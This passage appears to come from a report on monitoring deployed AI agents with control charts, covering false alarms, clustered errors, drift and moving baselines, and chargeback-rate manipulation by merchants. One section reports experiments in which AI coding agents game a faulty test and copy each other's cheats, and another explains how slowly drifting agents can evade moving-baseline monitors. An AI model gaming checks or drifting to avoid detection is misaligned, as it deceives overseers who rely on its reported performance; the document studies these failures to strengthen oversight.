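The Bonferroni correction makes false alarms very rare but misses most of the misbehaving systems, which is a bad trade-off if alarms are easy to check. Spiegelhalter and his co-authors, who helped to build the monitoring system for English hospitals, preferred to limit the false discovery rate. In practice, a limit of 10% usually led to a threshold near 0.1%. The regulator therefore adopted 0.1% as a fixed threshold, because one that changes with the data is hard to justify to the public.

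The regulator can also wait for more data. With twice as many decisions from each system, the fixed 0.1% rule would catch 4.2 of the 5 and still raise only one false alarm.

Continuous monitoring complicates these corrections. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any rule with a finite average time to a false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Even if no system ever misbehaves, the rule will eventually raise an alarm, and a regulator that reports then will report only false discoveries. They propose limiting the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time, which they call "error over patience". A regulator that accepts a 10% false discovery rate and expects to monitor for up to 365 days before reporting would set this limit at 0.1/365 per day.

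Monitoring many systems also lengthens the detection delay only slowly, because the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. If 1,000 retailers each ran a chart that averaged one false alarm every 740 days, there would be more than one false alarm a day in total. To reduce the total to one every 740 days, each chart must average one every 740,000 days. The delay in detecting a rise to 2.1% then grows from 29 days to about 83, but the delay for a rise to 2.4%, with a chart tuned to that rise, grows only from three days to seven. Monitoring many systems is therefore practical if the aim is to catch large faults.

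The staff time available to investigate alarms may determine the threshold before any of these calculations do. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that every detection needs a manual response, so operators must be able to specify an acceptable rate of false detections. A threshold that produces twenty alarms a week is no use to a team that can investigate only two. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, considered monitoring some 27,000 family doctors after one of them, Harold Shipman, had murdered more than 200 patients. They recommended treating an alarm as a screening result that leads to a cautious investigation, because many alarms would come from poor data or unusual patients.

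### When errors come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent. But copies of one model will tend to misread an unusual receipt in the same way, whereas human clerks might misread it in different ways. These shared errors cause *overdispersion*, which is more variation in a rate than independent errors would produce.

Suppose the day's 5,000 refund claims fall into clusters of 50 similar ones, and errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.02. This sounds negligible. It means that if the agent wrongly denies one claim, each of the other 49 has about a 4% chance of the same fate instead of 2%. For clusters of size $m$ and correlation $r$, the variance of the daily rate grows by a factor of

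$$1 + (m-1)\,r = 1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98.$$

The standard deviation therefore rises by about 41%. The Shewhart limit of 2.6%, which was three standard deviations above the baseline, is now 2.1 standard deviations above it. False alarms occur about once every 60 days instead of once every 740.

To restore the original interval, the retailer would have to raise the limit to about 2.84%. A CUSUM adjusted in the same way would take about 47 days to detect a rise to 2.1%, instead of 29. Clustering of this size thus adds as much delay as making false alarms ten times rarer.

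An operator can estimate overdispersion without knowing the clusters. Spiegelhalter and colleagues standardise each result, as with $z_t$ in Section 4, and average the squares. The average should be about 1 if errors are independent, and a value of 2 means the variance is twice as large as expected. Before averaging, they move the most extreme values in to a set percentile, for example the top and bottom 10% to the 90th and 10th percentiles, because the outliers they are looking for would otherwise widen the limits.

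This correction multiplies the chance variance. Another correction adds a fixed amount to it, which suits heavily used systems better if the underlying rate changes from day to day. Suppose changes in the mix of claims move the refund agent's underlying rate by a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. At 5,000 claims a day, this doubles the variance. At 500,000 claims a day, the standard deviation due to chance falls to 0.02 points, but the variation due to the mix stays at 0.2 points, so an uncorrected three-sigma chart would raise a false alarm on nearly four days in ten. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a chart designed for such large samples, with limits based partly on the differences between successive days.

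The choice of correction for overdispersion can determine who gets flagged. In English data on emergency admissions in 2006, the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust stayed outside the limits with the additive correction but not with the multiplicative one. Investigators later found sustained excess deaths there. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, applied three methods that allow for overdispersion to heart surgery at 41 British hospitals. Three hospitals were outliers under at least one of these methods, but only one was an outlier under all three. A method without a correction flagged several more.

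Widening the limits can also hide real differences in quality, because overdispersion may come from these as well as from poor adjustment for case mix. Sheila Bird, responding to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, objected that the regulator had accepted overdispersion as a nuisance when good management should reduce it. The same objection applies to AI. If an agent's errors come in bursts because it misreads one kind of receipt, the retailer should look for that fault before treating the bursts as normal variation.

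Clustering can extend across operators. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that institutions using the same model lose the benefit of having many decision-makers, because their errors become perfectly correlated. Using different suppliers may not fully solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the size of this excess depends partly on what one assumes independent models would do, for instance on questions that are hard for all of them. For a regulator with 1,000 systems, the 20 false alarms in a review are therefore only an average. If many systems share a model, most reviews may produce few false alarms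 and one may produce hundreds.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

Agents that work together can also copy each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass that test only by breaking a rule against tailoring code to the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

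Vaid then built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the earlier code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That is a 22-fold difference, whereas one wrongful denial in the refund example doubled the risk for similar claims. Cheating spread on one of the two problems, but on the other all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

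These results are good evidence that misbehaviour can cluster strongly, but they don't give a correlation that operators can put into the formula. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up undesired behaviour from a message board, but the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

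When misbehaviour spreads, cases cluster, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But a higher threshold delays the alarm, and the harm from waiting grows as the misbehaviour spreads. On the problem where cheating spread, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. One solution is to count affected teams instead of agents, so that a burst within one team counts once and a spread to other teams stands out.

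Another option is to account for harm that grows with each day of delay. In 1998, H. Vincent Poor showed how to modify the CUSUM when each further day of delay does $\beta$ times as much harm as the one before. The modified rule adds $\log\beta$ to the sum every day, which has much the same effect as a smaller allowance $k$. Weak evidence then stays in the sum longer, and very long delays become less likely.

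### Surprising or intolerable

A statistical threshold is set at a rate that would be surprising if nothing had changed, whereas a harm threshold, like the policy limit in Section 3, is set at the highest tolerable rate. Depending on the amount of data, a rate can cross one threshold without crossing the other. The refund agent makes about 1.8 million decisions a year, so a yearly rate of just over 2.03% would be three standard deviations above the 2.00% baseline, although the increase affects fewer than two more customers a day. If an agent that makes 50 decisions a day doubled its error rate from 2% to 4%, the increase would take about nine days to reach three standard deviations.

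*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) combines the two tests. The operator chooses how large an increase in the error rate to tolerate, and the monitor raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the increase over the baseline is larger than that. It treats smaller increases as benign, even when the evidence for them is strong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to cases with few human labels. It adds many automatic labels and uses the human labels to correct the bias in the automatic ones.

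Their version tests the average rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late fault. Suppose the refund agent runs at 2.0% for 300 days and then jumps to 2.8%, with a tolerance of 0.4 percentage points. The average since monitoring began will not pass 2.4% for another 300 days. An operator who cares about current harm should restart the average regularly or use only recent data.

A harm threshold also needs an allowance for chance, because a system whose true rate of harm is exactly at the limit will record a higher rate about half the time. When the English hospital regulator enforced targets for MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, it counted a hospital trust as meeting its target if the number of cases was no more than one standard deviation above it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues acknowledge that this can look lenient, but argue that the target concerns the risk to patients, which the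 number of cases measures only imperfectly.

### Tiers of response

An operator can set several thresholds on one chart, with a stronger response at each higher threshold. The figures below are for the CUSUM with $k = 0.25$, and the responses are examples.

| CUSUM threshold | Average time between false alarms | Delay at 2.1% | Delay at 2.4% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 days | 10 days | 2 days | An analyst reads a sample of denials |
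| 8 | 738 days | 29 days | 5 days | Staff approve every denial |
| 12.5 | about 7,400 days | 47 days | 8 days | The retailer suspends the agent |

The case for tiers is that a minor response can start early, because many false alarms are acceptable. Vaid's results suggest that acting early can matter a lot. When an honest agent posted a warning before the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the warning came with the cheat already marked as accepted. But a low tier helps only if analysts act on its alerts. If they learn to ignore an alert that comes every 40 days, the retailer in effect has only the higher thresholds.

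The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, bases its lowest threshold on plants' past performance and some of its higher ones on the risk of harm. According to its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the NRC set the first threshold so that about 95% of plants had stayed within it. Where it could model the risk, it set the second and third at the levels that would raise the yearly chance of reactor core damage by 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For unplanned emergency shutdowns, the thresholds are 3, 6 and 25 per 7,000 hours of operation. Passing the first may lead to closer oversight, passing the second requires specific action by the NRC, and passing the third means an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

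This tiered approach seems sensible for AI systems, since it lets operators investigate unusual rates and reserve intervention for dangerous ones. However, setting the higher thresholds requires a model of how the indicator relates to harm. The NRC set no upper thresholds for some indicators because it could not link them to harm. Few AI operators could do so today for indicators that measure harm less directly than wrongful denials do.

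### Public or secret thresholds

Publishing a threshold in advance stops the operator from moving it after an embarrassing result, and lets outsiders check that the operator responds as promised. Regulated companies also know what to aim for. The card network Visa, for example, publishes its limits on fraud and disputes.

The case for keeping the limit secret is that anyone who knows it can stay just below it. An operator with exact control over the number of wrongful denials could add 29 every day indefinitely without exceeding a published Shewhart limit of 130 a day. The published CUSUM allows a much smaller excess, because its sum starts to climb once the excess passes about 2.5 a day. A rule that accumulates evidence may therefore protect customers better than a weak rule kept secret.

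Keeping a threshold secret is useful only against someone who doesn't run the monitor. A retailer can keep its threshold out of documents that the agent reads, and a regulator can hide one from the retailer. The NRC publishes most of its indicators and thresholds but withholds details on plant security because they might help an attacker.

England's hospital regulator published its thresholds for national targets in advance, but withheld the data it used to choose hospitals for inspection until the inspections were over. It also inspected a random sample of the remaining hospitals, 10% at first and later 7.5%. In 2006, inspectors found that hospitals chosen using the data had wrongly declared compliance with 26% of the standards checked, compared with 13% for hospitals chosen at random. The data were therefore informative, but hospitals that appeared compliant could still be inspected. For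 AI systems, the equivalent would be to publish the alarm threshold and randomly audit decisions from systems that have not crossed it.

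## Gradual drift and moving baselines

The detection times in Sections 4 and 5 assume a fault that begins on one day and then stays the same size, but many faults grow gradually. A retailer's product range shifts away from the goods its agent handles well, policy documents go out of date a page at a time, and each of many small updates may make an agent slightly worse. The resulting gradual change in an outcome rate is called *drift*. It is hardest to detect with a baseline estimated from recent data, because the baseline drifts too.

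### Why a chart built for jumps misses a slow rise

Suppose the refund agent's rate of wrongful denials starts at 2.0% and climbs by 0.002 percentage points a day. After a year it is 2.73%, and the agent wrongly refuses about 36 more customers a day than it did at the start. Over the year, about 6,700 extra people lose a refund.

Now suppose the retailer compares each day with the average of the previous 30, and raises an alarm if the day is more than three standard deviations higher. Those 30 days are on average 15.5 days old, so the baseline trails the true rate by

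$$15.5 \times 0.002 = 0.031 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{0.031}{0.198} \approx 0.16 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

The gap never grows, because the baseline climbs as fast as the rate.

| Day | True rate | Average of previous 30 days | Gap from that average | Gap from a fixed 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.12% | 2.09% | 0.16 SD | 0.6 SD |
| 180 | 2.36% | 2.33% | 0.16 SD | 1.8 SD |
| 365 | 2.73% | 2.70% | 0.16 SD | 3.7 SD |

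The chart has about a 60% chance of raising at least one alarm during the year. That chance would be about 45% even if the agent had not changed, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of drift. A CUSUM with the same moving baseline would usually miss the rise too, because the daily gap of 0.16 is smaller than the allowance of 0.25 that the CUSUM subtracts.

With a fixed baseline of 2.0%, the same CUSUM catches the rise. On day $t$ the true rate is about $0.0101t$ standard deviations above the baseline, so it passes the allowance after 0.25/0.0101 ≈ 25 days. From then on the sum tends to climb, and after $s$ more days it has gained about $0.0101s^2/2$. It reaches the threshold of 8 when

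$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8}{0.0101}} \approx 40 \text{ days}.$$

That makes 65 days in total. Chance fluctuations usually trigger the alarm about a week earlier, so the retailer can expect it after about two months, when the rate is 2.12% and the agent has wrongly refused about 180 extra customers. The moving baseline matters more than the choice of chart in this example, since even a three-sigma chart would raise an alarm after about three months if its baseline were fixed.

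A longer reference window would help. The average of the previous 365 days trails the rate by 183 days, which would eventually produce a gap of 1.8 standard deviations. However, a long window takes longer to adjust to a legitimate change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that detectors comparing two windows of data may miss rapid changes if the windows are large and gradual changes if the windows are small.

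Some methods choose the window's length automatically. The best known, ADWIN, extends its window until it detects a change, then discards the older data. Another kind of detector tracks the number of decisions between errors instead of the error rate. According to *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026), this makes it much more sensitive to a gradual rise in errors. Even reliable detectors tend to take longer to detect gradual changes. In tests described in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), PITMonitor detected 96.2% of both abrupt and gradual changes, but took an average of 77 observations to detect the abrupt ones and 189 to detect the gradual ones.

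### When the baseline ought to move

A baseline fixed permanently at launch can cause repeated false alarms if the expected rate changes for a good reason. Suppose the retailer starts selling furniture, whose returns are harder to judge, and the expected rate rises permanently to 2.1%. The CUSUM will raise an alarm after about 29 days. If staff find nothing wrong and keep restarting the sum without changing the baseline, they will get about a dozen alarms a year. They will probably stop investigating them, and then miss a real fault.

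A fixed baseline can fail even faster if the measurement never stabilises. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied agents that predict what will happen next in their environment and monitored the size of their prediction errors. The errors varied so much in normal operation that a CUSUM raised false alarms more than 95% of the time.

Helm and colleagues examined the same difficulty in groups of agents that learn from each other. They simulated five agents built on the language model GPT-4o mini. Each agent began with the answers to some of 50 questions and had to ask the others for the rest. Forty of the answers never changed, but the other ten changed from time to time, like the answer to "Is it raining?" Agents that kept the first answer they learned fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that replaced old answers did much better, so in this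 simulation agents had to keep changing their behaviour to stay useful.

The researchers reduced the group's answers in each round to a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. The chart raised repeated alarms about ordinary learning when they fixed its limits using rounds 100 to 300, but few when they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 rounds.

They then proved that a moving baseline absorbs a lasting shift. Once every observation in the reference window comes from after the shift, the chart is comparing the new behaviour with itself, and an alarm is no more likely than before the shift. In the refund case, if the rate jumps from 2.0% to 2.4% and stays there, a chart with a 30-day window can detect the jump only during the first 30 days. Detection also becomes less likely during that time. The gap between the new rate and the baseline is two standard deviations on the first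 day, but only one after 15 days, when half the window comes from after the jump. There is roughly a one-in-six chance that the chart will raise no alarm in the 30 days, and any alarm after that would be due to chance.

Helm and colleagues also showed, with simulations and a theorem, that misbehaving agents that change slowly enough can influence a group without a moving baseline detecting them. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift.

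### How far the trade-off extends

The theorem about slow misbehaviour depends on strong assumptions. One is that in normal operation the measurements vary independently around a fixed mean. The researchers acknowledge that neither real systems nor their own simulations satisfy this assumption. They say the results extend to measurements that depend on each other to some degree, but that would still not cover a changing mean, and operators only need a moving baseline when the mean changes. The researchers also assume, rather than derive, how strongly the misbehaviour of some agents affects the measurement for the whole group.

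These gaps don't cast much doubt on the basic weakness. The refund calculation shows it without relying on the theorem, and any rule that compares today's rate only with the recent past has the same weakness.

A conjecture about all monitors goes well beyond the paper's results, which cover only two kinds of limits. The paper proves that moving limits can miss harmful drift and that fixed limits raise false alarms after a large legitimate change. It does not prove that fixed limits reliably catch slow harm, and Section 4 gives a reason to doubt it, because a three-sigma chart with a perfect fixed baseline takes more than four months to detect a rise to 2.1%.

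The conjecture is almost certainly true when a legitimate change and a harmful one produce exactly the same measurements, because no rule that uses only those measurements can tell them apart. But an operator can often measure something else. In the simulation, agents that updated their answers were still almost perfectly accurate on the 40 questions whose answers never changed. Comparing accuracy on those questions with a fixed baseline would not have flagged the learning and could still have revealed a decline. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even for monitors with access to agents' reasoning or internal activity, though they call this an open question.

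Operators should adjust the baseline only for changes they can identify as legitimate.

### Adapting to new cases without accepting new errors

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, ICML 2025) puts this idea into practice with a monitor that adapts when the mix of cases changes, but raises an alarm when the relationship between cases and outcomes changes. For the refund agent, the monitor would adapt to an increase in claims without receipts, but would raise an alarm if the error rate rose on claims of the same type.

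WATCH starts with a calibration set of cases with known outcomes. When the outcome of a new case arrives, the monitor ranks the model's error on that case by size among its errors on the calibration set. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A hypothetical gambler like the one in Section 4 bets that some ranks will be more common than others.

A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If it detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration set to match the new mix. Suppose people under 30 made up 20% of the calibration cases but are 40% of the new ones. Errors on younger people would then count twice as much as before, and errors on everyone else three quarters as much. If only the mix has changed and the weights are right, every rank is again equally likely and the gambler stops winning. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, the new cases may be too unlike the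 old ones for reweighting to work. An alarm with no detected change in the inputs suggests that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

In one experiment, WATCH monitored a model that predicts people's medical spending. The mix of people was changed in a way that did not make the predictions less reliable. A standard version without reweighting raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH did not. In another experiment, some of the images given to an image classifier were brightened. WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate brightening but did for the most severe level, whereas the standard version raised one even for mild brightening.

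They also compared how quickly WATCH detected harmful changes with the speed of the method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* (Section 5), which follows the error rate directly. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm. In the first pair of columns, each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the second pair, false alarms were at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

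| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Error rate, 1% limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases | Error rate, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict limit, but under the looser one it had a clear advantage only on the superconductor data. An operator that can accept an occasional false alarm therefore gains less speed from using WATCH, though it still took far less computing time than following the error rate directly.

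These results do not show how well WATCH handles slow drift, because the researchers introduced each harmful change at a single point. WATCH keeps adding new cases to the calibration set until the second monitor detects a change in the inputs. If the model slowly gets worse while the inputs stay the same, its recent errors will join the cases that new ones are compared with. This should matter less than with a 30-day window, because the early cases remain in the set.

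The method also needs the true outcome of every case, and it treats a change in the mix as harmless if the weights can account for it. That assumption is reasonable for claims after Christmas, but not if the agent has discouraged customers with simple claims from applying. Prinster and colleagues later found that their general theorem had omitted the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The version they tested isn't affected, but the condition could matter for AI agents if customers copy whatever wording has worked most recently. The researchers leave the extension to AI agents for future work.

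### Keeping a fixed point of comparison

The retailer can run an earlier version of the agent on the same claims as the current one, as suggested in Section 3. If the earlier version is always a frozen copy of the one it launched, the reference can't drift, and staff need to re-examine only the claims on which the two disagree. This comparison can detect small changes quickly. Suppose that on 20 of the day's 5,000 claims, one version wrongly denies a refund and the other does not. The difference between their daily totals of wrongful denials then has a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5. If the current version has become worse by 0.1 percentage points, or five denials a day, the cumulative excess should reach three standard deviations in about a week. It would take about five weeks against an exact fixed baseline, because differences between claims add to the variation.

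The copy still can't reveal a fault that both versions share, such as confusion over furniture returns. It also becomes less useful as the business changes. If it applies last year's returns policy, some of its decisions will differ from the current agent's because the policy changed, but if staff give it the new policy, it is no longer a completely fixed baseline. An operator that rents its model from another company may be unable to keep a copy.

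Fixed test cases take less work, since staff need to establish the right answers only once. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe how the US retailer Target uses a language model to judge its product recommendations on a scale from 1 to 10. The company that provides the judge could change it without notice, which would alter the scores even if the recommendations stayed the same. The researchers recommend periodically rescoring a fixed set of cases with the judge. Because the cases stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge.

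The retailer could do the same with old refund claims. But a fixed set gradually becomes less like current claims, and if its cases enter the agent's training data, the agent may do well on them while getting worse on other claims. The retailer could keep the old cases, add new ones each quarter, and report results for the two groups separately.

### Looking at several time scales

Target's system also compares scores over different periods. A check for abrupt changes runs every four hours and compares the latest scores with those from the last seven days, warning if the average falls by 1.5 points. A check for gradual changes compares the last seven days with the last 30 and warns at a gap of 1.0. Nesen and colleagues chose these thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured the resulting detection delays or false alarms.

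The gradual check has the same weakness as the 30-day refund chart. The seven-day average is centred 3.5 days ago and the 30-day average 15 days ago, so the check compares averages centred only 11.5 days apart. A steady fall of 0.08 points a day would produce a gap of about 0.9 between them. The average score could drop by 2.4 points in a month without triggering either check. Adding a comparison with the scores at launch would solve this.

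A more thorough approach is to try every possible date for the change. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) uses such a method to monitor a classifier's confidence in its answers. After each new observation, the method splits the whole record into "before" and "after" at every possible point and finds the split with the largest difference between the two parts. The alarm threshold accounts for the number of splits.

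This approach works for slow drift because it keeps the early data. In the refund example, the average for the second half of the record would exceed the average for the first half by four standard deviations after about 136 days. A CUSUM needs only two months, but it requires the correct baseline in advance. A method that detects any difference will also flag the legitimate change to furniture returns, so someone still has to find out what caused the difference.

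### Limiting how far the baseline can move

The retailer could let its baseline follow the last 30 days but require an investigation if the baseline passes 2.3%. With the slow rise in the example, the 30-day average would reach that limit after about 165 days, and by then about 1,400 extra customers would have lost refunds. This is much later than the CUSUM's alarm, but without the limit, the rate could keep drifting upward indefinitely without triggering an alarm on the moving chart. The 30-day average has a standard deviation of about 0.04 points, so chance alone would rarely take it far past the limit.

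Staff should measure the limit on baseline increases from launch rather than from the last reset. If each reset can raise the baseline by up to 0.1 percentage points, seven resets can take it from 2.0% to 2.7% without breaking the rule.

Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep". Each new drug may be only slightly worse than the one before it, but the losses add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for updates to a diagnostic model. Their rule accepted any update that improved either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other by at most five percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other.

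When each update had to pass a comparison with only the latest approved version, about nine were approved on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. When each update had to pass a comparison with every version approved so far, both measures ended within about one percentage point of where they started.

Comparing updates only with the original version also prevented most of this decline, but it did badly in a simulation where the proposed updates improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and better. Both measures finished at about 75%, compared with 80% when updates had to pass against all approved versions. A fixed launch baseline does not protect later improvements. If the refund agent's rate falls to 1.5% and then drifts back to 2.0%, comparing it with the launch baseline will not reveal the change, so the retailer should also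 compare the agent with its best past performance.

### Who should approve a reset

Resetting the baseline makes the current rate the new normal, so staff should do it because they have explained the change, not because the alarms are annoying. For the furniture returns, they could check whether the rise is confined to furniture and whether a sample of other claims still shows the old rate. If the rate has risen for kettles too, the new product line does not fully explain the rise, and a reset would hide a fault. The retailer should also keep the old baseline on record so that later reviewers can see how far the rate has moved in total.

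US medical device regulation already restricts what can serve as a new reference. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan of changes to its AI software and then make those changes without a new application for each. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has such a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before any of the planned changes were made. A changed version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

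Human approval is slow, which delays good updates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their rules, which compare each update with every approved version, cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between. An operator that changes its agent every week would probably need more frequent reviews, since far more changes could accumulate between reviews.

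Sometimes the old reference is no longer usable. *What Changed?* (2026) proposes that a monitor should report "incomparable" when old and new inputs barely overlap, because the data cannot show whether the system still treats similar cases the same way. The operator then has to collect more data or reset the reference. If the retailer moved entirely from kettles to furniture, its old record would contain almost nothing to compare with. The retailer should then treat the reset as a new launch and have staff re-examine a sample of furniture claims before accepting any rate as normal.

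## Operators who smooth or dilute the figures

The methods so far assume that the operator records the rate honestly. But the retailer decides what counts as a wrongful denial, employs the staff who re-examine claims, and calculates the rate. If that rate passes 2.6%, the retailer must pay people to take over all denials. It can avoid this by improving the agent or by lowering only the reported rate, and the second may be cheaper. An operator is *smoothing* when it keeps a reported rate steady or low without reducing the harm that the rate is meant to measure.

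An operator can smooth its figures while publishing only accurate numbers. The retailer, for example, could reduce appeals by moving its appeal form to a page that few customers find. The motive may not be sinister, since an operator may fear that a false alarm would close a good service.

Card payments offer unusually good evidence of how companies behave when an outcome rate can trigger scrutiny. Card networks have long used such a rate to identify merchants that may be cheating their customers, and lawsuits have made some of the companies' internal emails public.

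### How a dispute rate works as a tripwire

When a cardholder successfully disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card returns the money and recovers it from the merchant's bank, which collects it from the merchant. This reversal is called a *chargeback*. The merchant can contest it by sending evidence that the charge was valid.

Each month Visa divides each merchant's total fraud reports and disputes by its number of settled transactions, counting only sales in which the card was not physically present, such as online purchases. In the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, Visa classes a merchant as "excessive" if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and they amount to at least 1.5% of its transactions. The limit in these regions was 2.2% until 1 April 2026. Latin America and the Caribbean already had the 1.5% limit. In Central and Eastern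 Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the limit is 2.2%, with a minimum of 150 cases worth at least $75,000.

Merchants' banks have lower limits, because their rates are averages over many merchants. A bank is "above standard" at 0.5% and "excessive" at 0.7%.

A merchant that repeatedly exceeds its limit pays $8 for each further dispute or fraud report, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com. Losing the account is much worse, because a bank that closes an account for excessive chargebacks must add the merchant to MATCH, a list run by Mastercard, and many banks refuse merchants on that list.

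Suppose an online shop has 80,000 sales and 1,600 disputes in a month, a rate of 2.0%. To get below 1.5% honestly, it would have to prevent 401 of the disputes. It could instead add 26,667 sham sales that nobody will dispute, or split its business evenly between two accounts. Each account would still have a rate of 2.0%, but with only 800 disputes it would fall below the 1,500 minimum. Unless Visa linked the two accounts, neither would count as excessive.

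### What the FTC alleged and what courts found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has accused several companies of using these two methods. Most of the cases ended in settlements, so the claims about manipulated rates remained allegations. The 2026 ruling against the payment processor Cliq is an exception.

I Works sold supposedly free information about government grants and ways to earn money online. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014), customers who paid a few dollars for postage were then charged up to $189, plus monthly fees, for plans they had not knowingly joined. At the time, Visa's programme applied to merchants with at least 100 chargebacks in a month and a chargeback rate of at least 1%. The complaint alleges that CardFlex, which arranged card processing, and its sales agents opened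 at least 293 accounts for I Works under 30 company names. With that many accounts, a merchant could receive 29,007 chargebacks a month without any account reaching 100.

This practice is called *load balancing*. PYMNTS, a payments news site, quotes an executive as saying that the account names had to be "different enough so that Visa won't connect the dots" but similar enough for customers to recognise the charge.

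A court ruled against the I Works companies on five counts without a full trial, according to the FTC, and a jury convicted the owner of making false statements to a bank on account applications. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Johnson et al* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada put consumers' losses at $280.9 million. CardFlex settled in 2015, before any court had decided whether it helped I Works evade monitoring. Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, reported a judgment of $3.3 million, partly suspended.

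The FTC alleged that Apex Capital, which sold diet supplements and skin creams, combined load balancing with a second method, using prepaid gift cards to make thousands of tiny purchases from itself. These *microtransactions* never led to chargebacks, so they lowered the chargeback rate. The FTC's *Apex Capital First Amended Complaint* (2019) describes at least 32 companies in Wyoming and 37 in the UK, many with stand-in owners who received about $1,000 a month for signing account applications. According to the FTC, Apex's owners settled in 2019 and gave up assets worth an estimated $3 million to $6 million, and its Latvian payment processor later settled for $3.5 million.

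Chargebacks911 allegedly sold microtransactions as a service from 2013 to 2019. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023) says that more than 30 merchants used the service, which generated over four million sham sales, typically for a fee of $1 to $2 each. It quotes an email in which the chief executive told a client that it needed 6,775 such sales to reach a target rate of 2.75%. Another client asked for the sales to arrive "a little slower" to avoid suspicion. According to the FTC, the company settled under a proposed order that required it to stop using such techniques and pay Florida $150,000.

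At those prices, 26,667 sham sales would cost the shop in the example $27,000 to $53,000 in fees, while Visa's $8 charge for each of the shop's 1,600 disputes would total only $12,800. Dilution therefore makes sense mainly as a way to keep the account open, and heavier fines for high rates might make dilution more attractive.

### When the alarm works and nobody acts

CardFlex's 2015 settlement required the company, later renamed Cliq, to investigate high-risk clients whose chargeback rates passed set thresholds, and to close their accounts unless a written report showed that their practices were not deceptive. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, in its *Order Granting FTC Sanctions* (2026), found Cliq and two executives in contempt for violating these and other terms.

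The court found that Cliq knew that one client, the supplement seller Target Fulfillment, was running prepaid cards through its accounts to lower its chargeback rate. After the client admitted this at a meeting in March 2021, Cliq processed more than $36 million for it between April 2021 and December 2022. Despite these sham sales, the client's chargeback rate exceeded the 1% threshold every month from February 2021 to December 2022.

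Cliq had similar lapses with other merchants. It identified 168 merchants that had triggered the thresholds, failed to investigate 77 of them, and continued processing for 25 of those 77. When its bank demanded that it drop another client, Limitless, Cliq objected that closing Limitless and one other client would cost it 20% of its business. After the deadline for dropping Limitless, Cliq processed about $72 million more for it through shell companies, whose chargeback rates reached 18.4%.

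The FTC had asked for at least $52.9 million, a receiver to run Cliq and a lifetime industry ban for the two executives. The court imposed $6.5 million and refused the rest.

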